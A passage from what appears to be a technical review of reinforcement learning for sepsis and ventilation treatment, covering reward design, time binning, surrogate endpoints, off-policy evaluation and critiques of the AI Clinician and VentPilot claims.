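The simplest method credits every decision with the whole return. If the patient lives, all 18 decisions look good, including any that did harm, and the learner has to average over many patients to distinguish the helpful decisions from the harmful ones. It needs more patients when a decision has a small effect, such as the 2 percentage point difference in survival in the earlier example of two doses.

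Q-learning, the method Raghu and colleagues use, passes credit backwards one step at a time. It repeatedly moves its estimate for an action towards the target

$$r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. At first, only the estimate for the last decision reflects whether the patient lived. The next round of updates carries that information to the decision before it, and it may take about 18 rounds to reach the first decision. Errors travel the same way. The target uses the highest of 25 estimates, which is often one that is too high by chance, and each earlier step inherits the excess. Raghu and colleagues reduce this problem by using one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value. They also split each estimate into the value of the patient's condition and the advantage of the action,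 so that a patient who is nearly ready for discharge does not make every dose look good.

Discounting shrinks a reward with each step between it and the decision being valued. With a γ of 0.99, 0.83 of the final reward remains after 18 steps. But some studies judge survival at 90 days, and after the 540 four-hour steps in that period only 0.004 remains. The 15 points that Raghu and colleagues give for survival would then be worth 0.07 at the first decision. The artificial final step that Komorowski and colleagues added to each record avoids this, because the weeks after intensive care are not discounted. However, the decisions in intensive care then get the credit or blame for everything that happened later on the ward and at home.

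Raising γ to 0.999 would preserve 0.58 of the reward over 540 steps. But Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *IntelliLung* that a high γ can greatly increase the variance of value estimates learned from fixed records, especially if the records cover few of the possible treatments.

### When the record puts the effect before the cause

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning algorithms are designed for regular time steps. Researchers therefore usually bin the data, which means dividing the record into equal time windows, then averaging the measurements and combining the treatments in each window. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviews 50 studies of learning from health records. Researchers resampled the data into regular intervals in 43 of these studies, and only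 one of the other seven explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

When researchers bin measurements into time windows, they must choose which ones represent the patient's state at the time of a decision. Suppose a nurse finds high blood sugar at 10:20 and raises the insulin dose at 10:34, and both events fall in the window from 8:00 to 12:00. If the state is the average over that window, it includes readings taken after the dose changed, so it partly reflects the treatment's effect. The recommended remedy is to take the state from the previous window, when the blood sugar was still normal. But then the binned record shows a patient with normal blood sugar who received extra insulin and developed high blood sugar, as if the insulin had caused it.

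Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They found about 41,000 cases in which staff responded to a high or low reading by changing the dose in the expected direction. The median delay between a high reading and the dose change was 14 minutes. Binning reversed the apparent order of the reading and the dose change in more than 70% of cases, and the share rose with wider windows. This is roughly what one would expect, since two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same 1-hour window about 77% of the time and in the same 4-hour window about 94% of the time.

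The same reversal could occur in sepsis. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a doctor starts a vasopressor minutes later, the binned record may show a stable patient who received the drug and then collapsed. A model trained on such records could wrongly learn that vasopressors lower blood pressure. Sun and Tang also pair each treatment with measurements from the window before it, which keeps the treatment's effects out of the state but allows this reversal in their data.

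Frost and colleagues used a simulated trial of 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes to find out how much binning harms a policy. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts their simulator in place of animal studies. A partly trained agent acted as the doctor and adjusted insulin at random intervals of between 10 minutes and 2 hours. Three algorithms then learned from the agent's records, either with the original timings or after resampling, and treated new virtual patients.

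The two algorithms designed to improve on the recorded treatment clearly outperformed the simulated doctor when trained on the original timings. When the training data were binned into 4-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than they did with the original timings. The usual retrospective evaluation did not reveal the problem because it used the same binned data.

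The reward in this trial was prompt and accurate, since it depended on blood sugar at every 10-minute step, so binning alone spoiled the learning. The size of the loss may be different in sepsis, however. The simulated doctor changed the dose every 65 minutes on average, so a 4-hour window merged three or four decisions into one. The intervals were also random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates.

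Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the original decision times and discounting by the time between decisions. If the next decision comes after Δ*t*, the learner multiplies the value of the next state by γ^Δ*t* instead of γ. This requires a slightly more complicated algorithm, but suitable ones already exist.

### Shorter steps

A more modest change is to shorten the windows. Sun and Tang compared windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 intensive care stays, using the same patients and training procedure for each. They tested each policy on data divided into all four window lengths, converting the doses where necessary. Because their reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, the scores below are estimated survival percentages. The doctors' score was 94.1.

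| Step size in training | Score on 1-hour data (95% interval) | Score on 4-hour data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) |

These results are for the more stable of two training methods. Sun and Tang conclude that policies with 1-hour and 2-hour steps performed best overall, but the differences are small and the intervals overlap. A 4-hour policy has the highest score in the table, but that score is based on the equivalent of only about 26 patients, out of roughly 2,750 in the test set.

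Changing the step length also changed how heavily the final reward was discounted, because Sun and Tang used a γ of 0.99 per step in training, whatever the step's length. Over 72 hours, this leaves 0.91 of the final reward with 8-hour steps but only 0.49 with 1-hour steps, so training with 1-hour steps put more weight on reaching survival quickly. Shorter steps also spread the same outcome over more decisions, 72 with 1-hour steps. On present evidence, the 4-hour convention looks hard to defend, but nobody has shown which step length would be best for septic patients.

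### Intermediate rewards that cancel out

Another way to deal with a late outcome is to give the learner intermediate rewards, which is known as reward shaping. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes the trade-off. A reward for survival alone is simple and relatively hard to misspecify, but the learner needs more data and estimates of a policy's value vary more. Reward shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change what the learner optimizes.

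In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. It starts with a potential Φ(*s*), a function that assigns a number to every state, such as a higher number for a healthier patient. After each step, the learner receives an extra reward of

$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Over an episode of *T* steps, these extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

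Every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its terms cancel. If Φ is zero once the episode has ended, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The patient was already in state *s*₀ before the policy did anything, so no action can change this amount. The same argument applies from any later state, which gives

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

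where *Q′* is the expected return with shaping. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best action remains the best.

Suppose the potential Φ is the negative of the SOFA score, and there is no discounting. If a patient's score goes from 8 to 11 and back to 8, shaping subtracts 3 points from the reward as the score rises and adds 3 as it falls. The changes cancel out, but the learner gets feedback on a harmful dose at the next step instead of at the end of the stay. If Φ equaled the expected return under the best policy, the average shaped reward for each action would be its advantage, and the learner would only need to look one step ahead.

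In practice Φ is a guess, and a poor guess slows learning, though in theory it does not change the final result. This guarantee is weaker for a policy trained on a limited set of hospital records, because the learner may never find the best policy, and Φ can then influence which inferior policy it learns.

### The usual sepsis reward

The most widely copied sepsis reward only partly follows this rule. Besides the final 15 or −15 points, Raghu and colleagues reward each step before the last with

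$$r=-0.025\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA unchanged and above }0]-0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA}-2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

where Δ is the change since the previous step and the bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Raghu and colleagues included it because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average change, and they wanted to limit the effect of any one change to 2 points.

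Without discounting, the rewards for changes in SOFA cancel when the score returns to its starting value, as in the example above. The rewards for changes in lactate do not, because tanh reduces a large change by a greater proportion than a small one. For the lactate term alone, a jump from 2 to 4 subtracts 2 × tanh(2), or 1.93 points. If lactate then returns to 2 in four equal steps, each step adds 2 × tanh(0.5), or 0.92 points, for a total of 3.70. The learner therefore gains 1.77 points overall, although lactate is back where it started. Because the rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, raising the chance of survival by 5.9 percentage points would add the same amount to the expected reward.

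It would probably be hard for a policy to exploit the flaw by raising lactate, but the flaw also distorts the credit for ordinary treatment. Lowering lactate from 4 to 2 in one step earns 1.93 points, and doing it over four steps earns almost twice as much, even though rapid clearance is usually the better sign. A potential based on the tanh of the lactate level, instead of the tanh of its change, would still limit the effect of large swings, and its terms would cancel.

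SOFA has a different problem, similar to that of the vasopressor penalty in MedGym. As Wang and colleagues note, its circulation score depends partly on the dose of vasopressor. Low blood pressure alone scores 1 point, but a patient on any dose of noradrenaline, the usual vasopressor in sepsis, scores 3 or 4. Starting the drug in a patient with low blood pressure therefore raises the score by at least 2 points and reduces the learner's reward by at least 0.25.

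Researchers have reused this reward for years. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) adopts the same weights but bases the final reward on survival at 90 days, where Raghu and colleagues used survival of the intensive care stay. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, keep the form of the reward and let clinicians set the weights. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts one point for each one-point rise in SOFA, eight times as much as Raghu and colleagues, but keeps their weight on lactate. A one-unit rise in lactate then lowers the reward as much as a 1.5-point rise in SOFA, compared with a 12-point rise in the original. This group also chose its weights after trying several, and no clinical evidence shows which ratio is right.

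The 2022 version also subtracts 0.1 at every step for each point of the current SOFA score. The learner therefore loses 1 point per step when a patient has a score of 10. If such a patient will die whatever the treatment, the total reward is higher when death comes sooner.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, provide some evidence that a system aiming for short-term improvement can overdose patients. They gave three language models a simulator that predicts how a septic patient will respond to a dose over the next 4 hours. All three then overdosed patients slightly more often. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate rose from 2.18% to 2.87%. Medical experts checked a sample of 241 episodes and found that the models with the simulator overdosed patients in 7.1% to 10.3% of episodes, typically because they aimed for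 a quick recovery in blood pressure and did not account for the later harm from too much fluid or vasopressor.

Wu and colleagues then trained their own model on whole simulated courses of treatment, using the same rewards as Raghu and colleagues for each step and for survival. The model overdosed patients in only 0.8% of episodes. But Wu and colleagues also subtracted 10 points for breaking sepsis guidelines, a penalty two-thirds the size of the reward for survival, so training on whole courses may explain only part of the low overdose rate.

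### Ventilator-free days

Some outcomes come sooner than 90-day survival and depend more directly on the treatment. Survival on a ventilator depends heavily on the underlying disease, so several large trials of ventilation have instead used ventilator-free days. This is roughly the number of days in the first 28 when the patient is alive and breathing without the machine. Yousuf and colleagues worked with clinicians to turn this measure into a reward and trained policies on the records of 12,572 patients.

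Yousuf and colleagues' definition can give a patient who dies a higher score than one who survives, because it counts the days between leaving the ventilator and death. Some trials instead give zero days to anyone who dies within the 28 days. Under Yousuf and colleagues' definition, a patient who comes off the ventilator after 6 days and dies on day 20 scores 14, while a patient who needs the ventilator for 16 days and survives scores 12.

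The full reward has three parts at each hourly step. The policy earns up to 1 point for keeping seven measurements, including blood oxygen and blood pressure, within safe ranges. It loses 1 point for the passing hour, to discourage prolonged ventilation. It also receives a reward proportional to the patient's eventual number of ventilator-free days. When Yousuf and colleagues gave this last reward only at the end, the results were very sensitive to its weight. A large weight outweighed the safe-range rewards, while a small one had little influence on early decisions unless γ was high. They therefore gave the same amount at every step.

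This removes the delay, but it gives every hour equal credit regardless of which hours mattered. It also distorts the total reward. A patient who spends *d* days on the ventilator generates 24*d* hourly rewards, each proportional to 28 − *d*. Without discounting, the total is proportional to *d*(28 − *d*), which is highest at 14 days. The hourly penalty can outweigh this effect if the weight is small enough. It probably did here, since the estimated return of the doctors' treatment was negative.

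Yousuf and colleagues compared the values learned under different rewards with the time patients spent in the safe ranges. The correlation was 0.37 with their reward, but 0.04 when they combined the same safe-range rewards with a final reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. They take this as support for using ventilator-free days over mortality. But a final reward of 100 far outweighs hourly rewards of at most 1, so the comparison may mostly reflect the size of the mortality reward, and a smaller one might have done as well. Longer episodes had lower values under both rewards, with the same correlation of −0.33. The researchers plan to test their policies in hospitals, which is the only way to find out whether patients benefit.

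### An automated reward design

In medR, Xu and colleagues build the reward from potentials and have a language model write it. The model chooses the important measurements for a disease and writes a function that scores how close each one is to normal. Old measurements count for less than recent ones, and the whole potential shrinks as the stay goes on. The reward at each step is the change in this potential minus a cost for the treatment given:

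$$r_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\,C(a_t)$$

Xu and colleagues leave death out of the formula and use survival data indirectly. They tell the language model how strongly each measurement correlates with death, and later use survival data to help choose among candidate rewards. They argue that shaping a survival reward preserves the best policy for survival, but preserving that policy is useful only if survival alone is an adequate measure of good care.

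medR rewards changes in a patient's condition, so a policy earns nothing further while the patient stays the same. The ventilation reward in *medDreamer*, an earlier system by several of the same researchers, gives a bonus at every step when blood oxygen and blood pressure are within range. A policy could therefore earn more by keeping a patient on the ventilator longer.

Because medR has no separate reward for the outcome, the total return after the cancellation is γ^*T*Φ(*s*_*T*, *T*) − Φ(*s*₀, 0), minus the discounted treatment penalties. The best policy therefore balances the patient's measured condition at the last step against those penalties. Apart from the penalties, the rewards at each step still add up to a single late result, measured by laboratory values and vital signs instead of survival. If Φ were zero at the end, as the usual guarantee requires, only the treatment penalties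 would depend on the policy, and the best policy would be to treat as little as possible.

Xu and colleagues tested medR on sepsis, ventilation and dialysis. For sepsis, where higher scores are better, medR scored −12.4, a policy trained on SOFA alone scored −13.1, and one trained on survival alone scored −45.3. The difference between medR and the SOFA policy is within the margin of error. The scores come from a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. That reward probably resembles medR's rewards more than it resembles a count of survivors, which puts the survival policy at a disadvantage.

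When Xu and colleagues removed the potential from the sepsis reward, the reward's correlation with a combined measure of survival and stable SOFA fell from 0.68 to 0.44. The potential therefore helps the reward track how patients fared under their doctors' treatment. But a policy trained on the reward will choose other treatments, and the correlation may not hold for those.

### Surrogate endpoints

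Medical researchers faced this problem long before anyone applied reinforcement learning to hospital records. A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement used in place of a later patient outcome. The best-known warning about surrogates comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them in the belief that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief by randomly assigning patients to the drugs or a placebo, after an initial test to select only those whose premature beats the drugs suppressed. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Although the drugs suppressed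 the premature beats, they more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could also trigger fatal rhythms.

In 1989, the year the CAST researchers reported their first results, the statistician Ross Prentice published a formal criterion for surrogates. He proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the final outcome. The central condition is

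$$P(Y\mid S,A)=P(Y\mid S)$$

where *Y* is the final outcome, *S* the surrogate and *A* the treatment. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must tell us nothing more about the outcome. The drugs in CAST failed this condition because they affected survival in a way that the count of premature beats did not capture.

For a sepsis reward based on SOFA and lactate, the condition would mean that two patients with the same values after treatment have the same chance of survival, even if one received far more fluid. This is doubtful because excess fluid can cause delayed harm. A correlation with survival does not show that the condition holds. Premature heartbeats were also correlated with death, and they would have passed the kind of test that Xu and colleagues use to select rewards.

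Some surrogates have been much more reliable. Regulators accept lower blood pressure as evidence for new blood pressure drugs, and less virus in the blood as evidence for HIV drugs, because many earlier treatments that improved these measurements also improved patients' health. However, a surrogate is more likely to fail when it is used to train a policy than when it is used to judge a single drug. The learner searches through a huge number of treatment sequences for those that improve the measurement most, and some of them may do so without helping the patient.

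### Predicting late outcomes from several early ones

One response is to combine several early measurements, in the hope that together they capture the ways a treatment can help or harm. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *The Surrogate Index*. They start with older data that include both the early measurements *S* and the final outcome *Y*, and fit a model of the expected outcome:

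$$h(S,X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,X]$$

where *X* stands for what was known about each person before treatment. In a new experiment, they calculate *h* for everyone as soon as the early measurements are available. The difference between the average *h* in the treated group and in the control group is the estimated effect on the final outcome.

They tested the method on a job training programme in California. They could estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years from employment in the first year and a half. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the actual nine-year results, because the index leaves out the variation in later employment that the early figures don't predict.

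The method requires a fair comparison between the treated and control groups, which randomisation provides. Prentice's condition must also hold for the early measurements taken together, and the relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the older data as in the new experiment. In sepsis, an index that combined blood pressure with lactate, kidney function, oxygen levels and fluid retention would probably capture more of the harm from excess fluid than SOFA and lactate do. But an index built on data from patients who had never taken encainide would probably have predicted that the drug would save lives, unless one of its measurements reflected the risk of fatal rhythms.

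A learner can also keep treating new patients while it waits for the real outcomes. Researchers have studied this mainly for bandits, learning systems that choose repeatedly among a few options and treat each choice as a separate problem, so they don't have to divide credit for an outcome among a long sequence of decisions. Joulani, György and Szepesvári showed in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) that when outcomes are random draws from fixed distributions, delays add to the learner's total loss instead of multiplying it. The added loss depends on how many results are outstanding. A hospital that enrols 10 patients a day and waits 90 days for each result would have about 900 patients outstanding, which is tolerable in a trial of many thousands but not in a small one.

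Such methods usually assume that the length of the delay does not depend on the result. In medicine it does, because the hospital may learn of a death on the day it happens but cannot confirm 90-day survival until day 90. For the first 90 days, every known outcome is a death. If two treatments have the same 90-day death rate but deaths occur earlier with one, that treatment will look worse for weeks. Statistical methods for survival data can correct for this by accounting for how long each patient has been observed.

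McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) combine early and late results in *Impatient Bandits*, a method for recommending Spotify podcasts that listeners will return to over two months. The system updates its prediction of each listener's two-month total over time, so it can learn something from a recent recommendation and more from an older one. It uses earlier shows to learn how early listening relates to later listening, and assumes that new shows will follow the same pattern. That assumption is riskier for a new treatment, which may affect survival in ways that no earlier treatment did.

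## Estimating a treatment policy's value from old records

A treatment policy learned from hospital records is hard to evaluate because nobody knows what would have happened to a patient under a treatment the doctors did not give. If the policy recommends a vasopressor and the doctor gave fluid, the record shows only what happened after the fluid. Researchers cannot ethically try the policy on patients without some reason to think it is safe, so they first estimate its value from the records of patients whose doctors chose treatments without it. This is called off-policy evaluation, and most published claims that a learned policy would save lives depend on it.

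### Importance sampling

The simplest method, importance sampling, gives extra weight to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Suppose doctors gave a high dose to 20 of 100 similar patients, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 5, so together they represent all 100, and the other 80 get a weight of zero.

For a stay with many decisions, the weight is a product with one factor per decision:

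$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here π_e is the policy under evaluation and π_b is the doctors' policy, which researchers estimate from how often doctors chose each action in each state. The estimated value of the new policy is the average, over all *N* patients, of weight times return:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n$$

The probability of a particular stay depends on the doctors' choices and on how the patient responds to each treatment. The responses are equally likely whichever policy chose the treatment, so they cancel out of the ratio and nobody has to model them. This requires the recorded state to include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Doctors must also have given, at least sometimes, every treatment the new policy recommends.

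Most learned policies recommend a single action in each state, so a stay gets zero weight if the doctor departs from the policy even once. If doctors match the policy with probability 0.8 at each of 18 steps, they match it throughout in 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8%, of stays. That leaves about 360 stays out of 20,000, each representing about 56. The table shows how much data remains at other rates of agreement, and with hourly steps over the same 72 hours.

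| Chance of a match at each step | Matching stays out of 20,000, 18 steps | Matching stays out of 20,000, 72 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7,944 | 498 |
| 0.90 | 3,002 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 360 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement of 80% is generous when there are 25 possible actions.

### Effective sample size

Even the remaining stays may not count equally. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate of about the same precision, and the usual formula is

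$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

The effective sample size of 360 equally weighted patients is 360, but it falls to about 20 if one patient has 100 times the weight of each of the others.

Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy and evaluated it on 3,855 patients, of whom only 25 on average had a weight above zero. With 25 patients and a death rate of about 21%, the margin of error is roughly ±16 percentage points, which would hide almost any plausible benefit. They also evaluated a policy that always picks the doctors' most common action, which is the closest a fixed policy can come to ordinary practice. Its effective sample size was only 167.

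The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short stay gives the doctors and the policy fewer chances to disagree. In principle, a few long matching stays with very large weights would make up for the missing ones, but a sample this small may contain none. The same problem made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors look better than any other policy tested, including the doctors' own, because the only patients who match it are those who never needed either treatment.

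Large weights can also produce impossible estimates. Gottesman and colleagues used the basic formula and got estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Researchers therefore usually divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, which keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest returns in the data. This version, called weighted importance sampling, is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. Gottesman and colleagues warn that when the basic version varies this much, the weighted version deserves little confidence either.

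### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does not need whole stays to match. It estimates the return expected from each action if the policy being judged makes all the later decisions. The analyst starts with a rough guess for *Q* and repeatedly refits it to the target

$$r_t+\gamma\,Q\bigl(s_{t+1},\pi_e(s_{t+1})\bigr)$$

This is the Q-learning target, except that it uses the policy's choice in the next state instead of the action with the highest estimate. Once the estimates settle, the analyst averages *Q* over the patients' starting states, using the policy's first action for each. A stay in which doctor and policy agreed only once is still useful, because every step provides information about its own state and action.

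Fitting a model of expected returns requires more assumptions than importance sampling. Both methods require the recorded state to capture what influenced the doctors. The fitted model also requires that the next state depend only on the current state and action, and it must be flexible enough to represent the true expected returns. If doctors rarely gave the dose the policy recommends, the model extrapolates from other doses or other patients and may still produce a precise-looking number. With importance sampling, a small effective sample size reveals the shortage of data.

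Some studies skip both methods and report the values that the learning algorithm estimated during training. These are usually too high, because the algorithm chooses the actions with the highest estimates. Suppose 25 doses all lead to 80% survival, and the records contain 30 patients on each. The dose with the best record will, on average, show about 93% survival by chance.

Gottesman and colleagues show how high such estimates can go. They gave 100 points for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor γ of 0.95. On this scale, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would be worth about 51 if stays were as long as before. The value calculated from their learned model was about 70, which implies no deaths and stays roughly half as long. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) found that, in a Korean stroke registry, the learner's own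 estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from FQE.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known claim based on off-policy evaluation comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They used 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and held back a fifth for evaluation. They built 500 versions of the model, each with a different grouping of patients' conditions, and kept the one with the best worst-case estimate from weighted importance sampling. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, from a database run by the device maker Philips.

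On the second database, the median estimate was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the learned one, on a scale from −100 for certain death to 100 for certain survival. The doctors' figure roughly matches their patients' actual hospital mortality of 16.4%, after discounting. The learned policy's figure implies that fewer than 8% of patients would die. Cutting mortality by more than half would be extraordinary in a disease where, as the same paper points out, 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments that lower mortality had all failed.

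The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30% of the time. As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues showed that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as doses went further above or below them.

Four months later, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published a critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed to a chart in the original paper in which a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They also argued that the evaluation allowed difficult cases to drop out of the policy's score. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it is excluded from the policy's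 score if the policy would have recommended a different treatment. With unlimited data this would be harmless, since other very sick patients would have received the recommended treatment and would carry large weights. With few such patients, the score comes mainly from easier cases.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system. In one example, their version recommended no treatment for hours while a patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. This is weaker evidence because their policy differed from the original. They used hourly steps instead of 4-hour ones and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors.

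Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) made these objections to the reconstruction in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Like Gottesman and colleagues, they attributed the no-drug result to the estimate using only the healthiest patients. They denied that this had also inflated the learned policy's score. If it had, they argued, the policy would have recommended no drugs for most patients, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

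That argument is inconclusive because the policy's recommendations came from a simulation built from the records, and importance sampling was used only afterwards, to score the finished policies and choose among them. A policy can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still get a score that depends on a small, unrepresentative group of patients.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their simulation of the doctors' policy predicted 22.47% mortality, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is a useful check on the simulation, but it barely tests the predictions for treatments that doctors seldom gave. Ji and colleagues later found implausibly early discharges when they simulated the learned policy.

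Komorowski and colleagues took some precautions. They excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the records, and in 513 of the 750 patient conditions, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. But 5% is very low for evaluation, because at that rate a patient's treatment matches the recommendation twice in a row only once in 400 attempts. To avoid discarding nearly all patients, they evaluated a softened policy that follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. Every patient then has some weight, but a single mismatch still makes that weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, if doctors were equally likely to choose either action.

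The second piece of evidence, the low mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's, has a simpler flaw. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three graphs had the same U shape, with the lowest mortality where doctors agreed with the policy, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so patients whose doses are close to almost any low dose are more likely to survive. Most doses in the random and learned policies were low on the graph's scale, because only the top quarter of recorded doses is large.

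Komorowski and Aldo Faisal also co-wrote that analysis, so the two sides of the dispute were less separate than Jeter and colleagues' tone suggests. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective testing. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which studied how clinicians responded to recommendations based on the AI Clinician, cites an estimate that such models could cut sepsis mortality from around 13% to around 5%. No trial appears to have tested whether patients live longer when doctors follow the system's advice.

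### Policies that change with the set-up

Even with a perfect evaluation method, the same records can yield very different policies. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues trained a widely used form of Q-learning on records from 7,956 sepsis patients, varying one part of the set-up at a time. They changed whether the state included past treatment, whether steps lasted 1 or 4 hours, and whether the reward was a short-term change in predicted mortality or a longer-term mix of survival and organ failure. They also tried two standard networks for summarising a patient's history, and repeated the training with different random starting values.

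All five changes affected the mix of doses the policy recommended. Some of this sensitivity makes medical sense. Vasopressors can have long-term effects on the heart and blood vessels that do not show up in the next few measurements, so the recommended dose should depend on what the patient has already received. But there is no medical reason for it to depend on the random numbers that start the training. Lu and colleagues compared only the overall mix of doses, which can be the same for two policies that disagree about individual patients, so their comparison probably understates the problem.

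Gottesman and colleagues compared policies' individual recommendations. They sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated the process with different random starts for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. Two policies that disagree this often can't both be close to optimal unless the choice between their doses hardly matters.

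In a 2024 critique of the field, Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset, changing the algorithms, the reward, the evaluation method and other parts of the set-up. The algorithms' apparent performance varied substantially, and under some combinations a random policy scored higher than the trained ones. Choosing doses at random would surely be dangerous in septic shock, so these results cast doubt on the evaluation as much as on the training. Scoring a random policy is an easy way to test an evaluation method. If the method ranks random dosing above the doctors' treatment, its score for a policy learned from the same data provides very little evidence of that policy's value.

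### VentPilot and recent retrospective claims

Researchers have continued to report large benefits from retrospective data. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses the 2025 OVISS study, which used reinforcement learning to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin, another drug that raises blood pressure. The study used the records of more than 14,000 patients to project that following the model would lower the odds of death by 19%.

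A more recent example is VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings and considers intensive care doctors' preferences. A team from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic and two other American institutions published it on October 1, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), the study included 4,296 adults. The team developed the system using data from 3,002 patients and tested it on the records of 283 others in Seoul and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic.

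The team compared patients whose treatment was close to what VentPilot would have advised with patients whose treatment was less close, after weighting the two groups to make them more comparable. The first group had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic. FQE also gave a higher estimated value for VentPilot than for the doctors, but that estimate is in units of the study's reward, so it does not confirm the difference in days.

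Nobody had assigned these patients to have VentPilot's advice followed or ignored, so the difference in days is only an association. Azra Bihorac, who works on similar methods, points out in Nonalgorithmic that agreement may be more common in patients who are easier to manage. To see how large this effect can be, suppose half of all patients are straightforward and average 20 ventilator-free days, while the other half have complications and average 8. Doctors' settings closely match the system's for 70% of the straightforward patients and 40% of the complicated ones. The high-agreement group then averages 15.6 days and the low-agreement group 12.0, a difference of 3.6 days, even if the advice has no effect.

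Weighting would remove this gap if the records contained everything that made patients complicated. But a doctor may change a setting because of something the database captures poorly, such as how hard the patient seems to be working to breathe. Finding a difference at a second hospital makes it less likely that a quirk of one database caused it, but unrecorded differences between patients could still explain it, since doctors everywhere treat complicated patients differently.

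Some prospective studies are under way, but collecting new data does not by itself solve the problem. In the protocol for *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, an international study, the main measure is the share of time in which the system's recommended settings match the doctors' choices. This can show whether the system works with live data and gives broadly conventional advice, but not whether it benefits patients, because a system that always agreed with the doctors would score perfectly without changing any treatment.

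### Policies that stay close to ordinary practice

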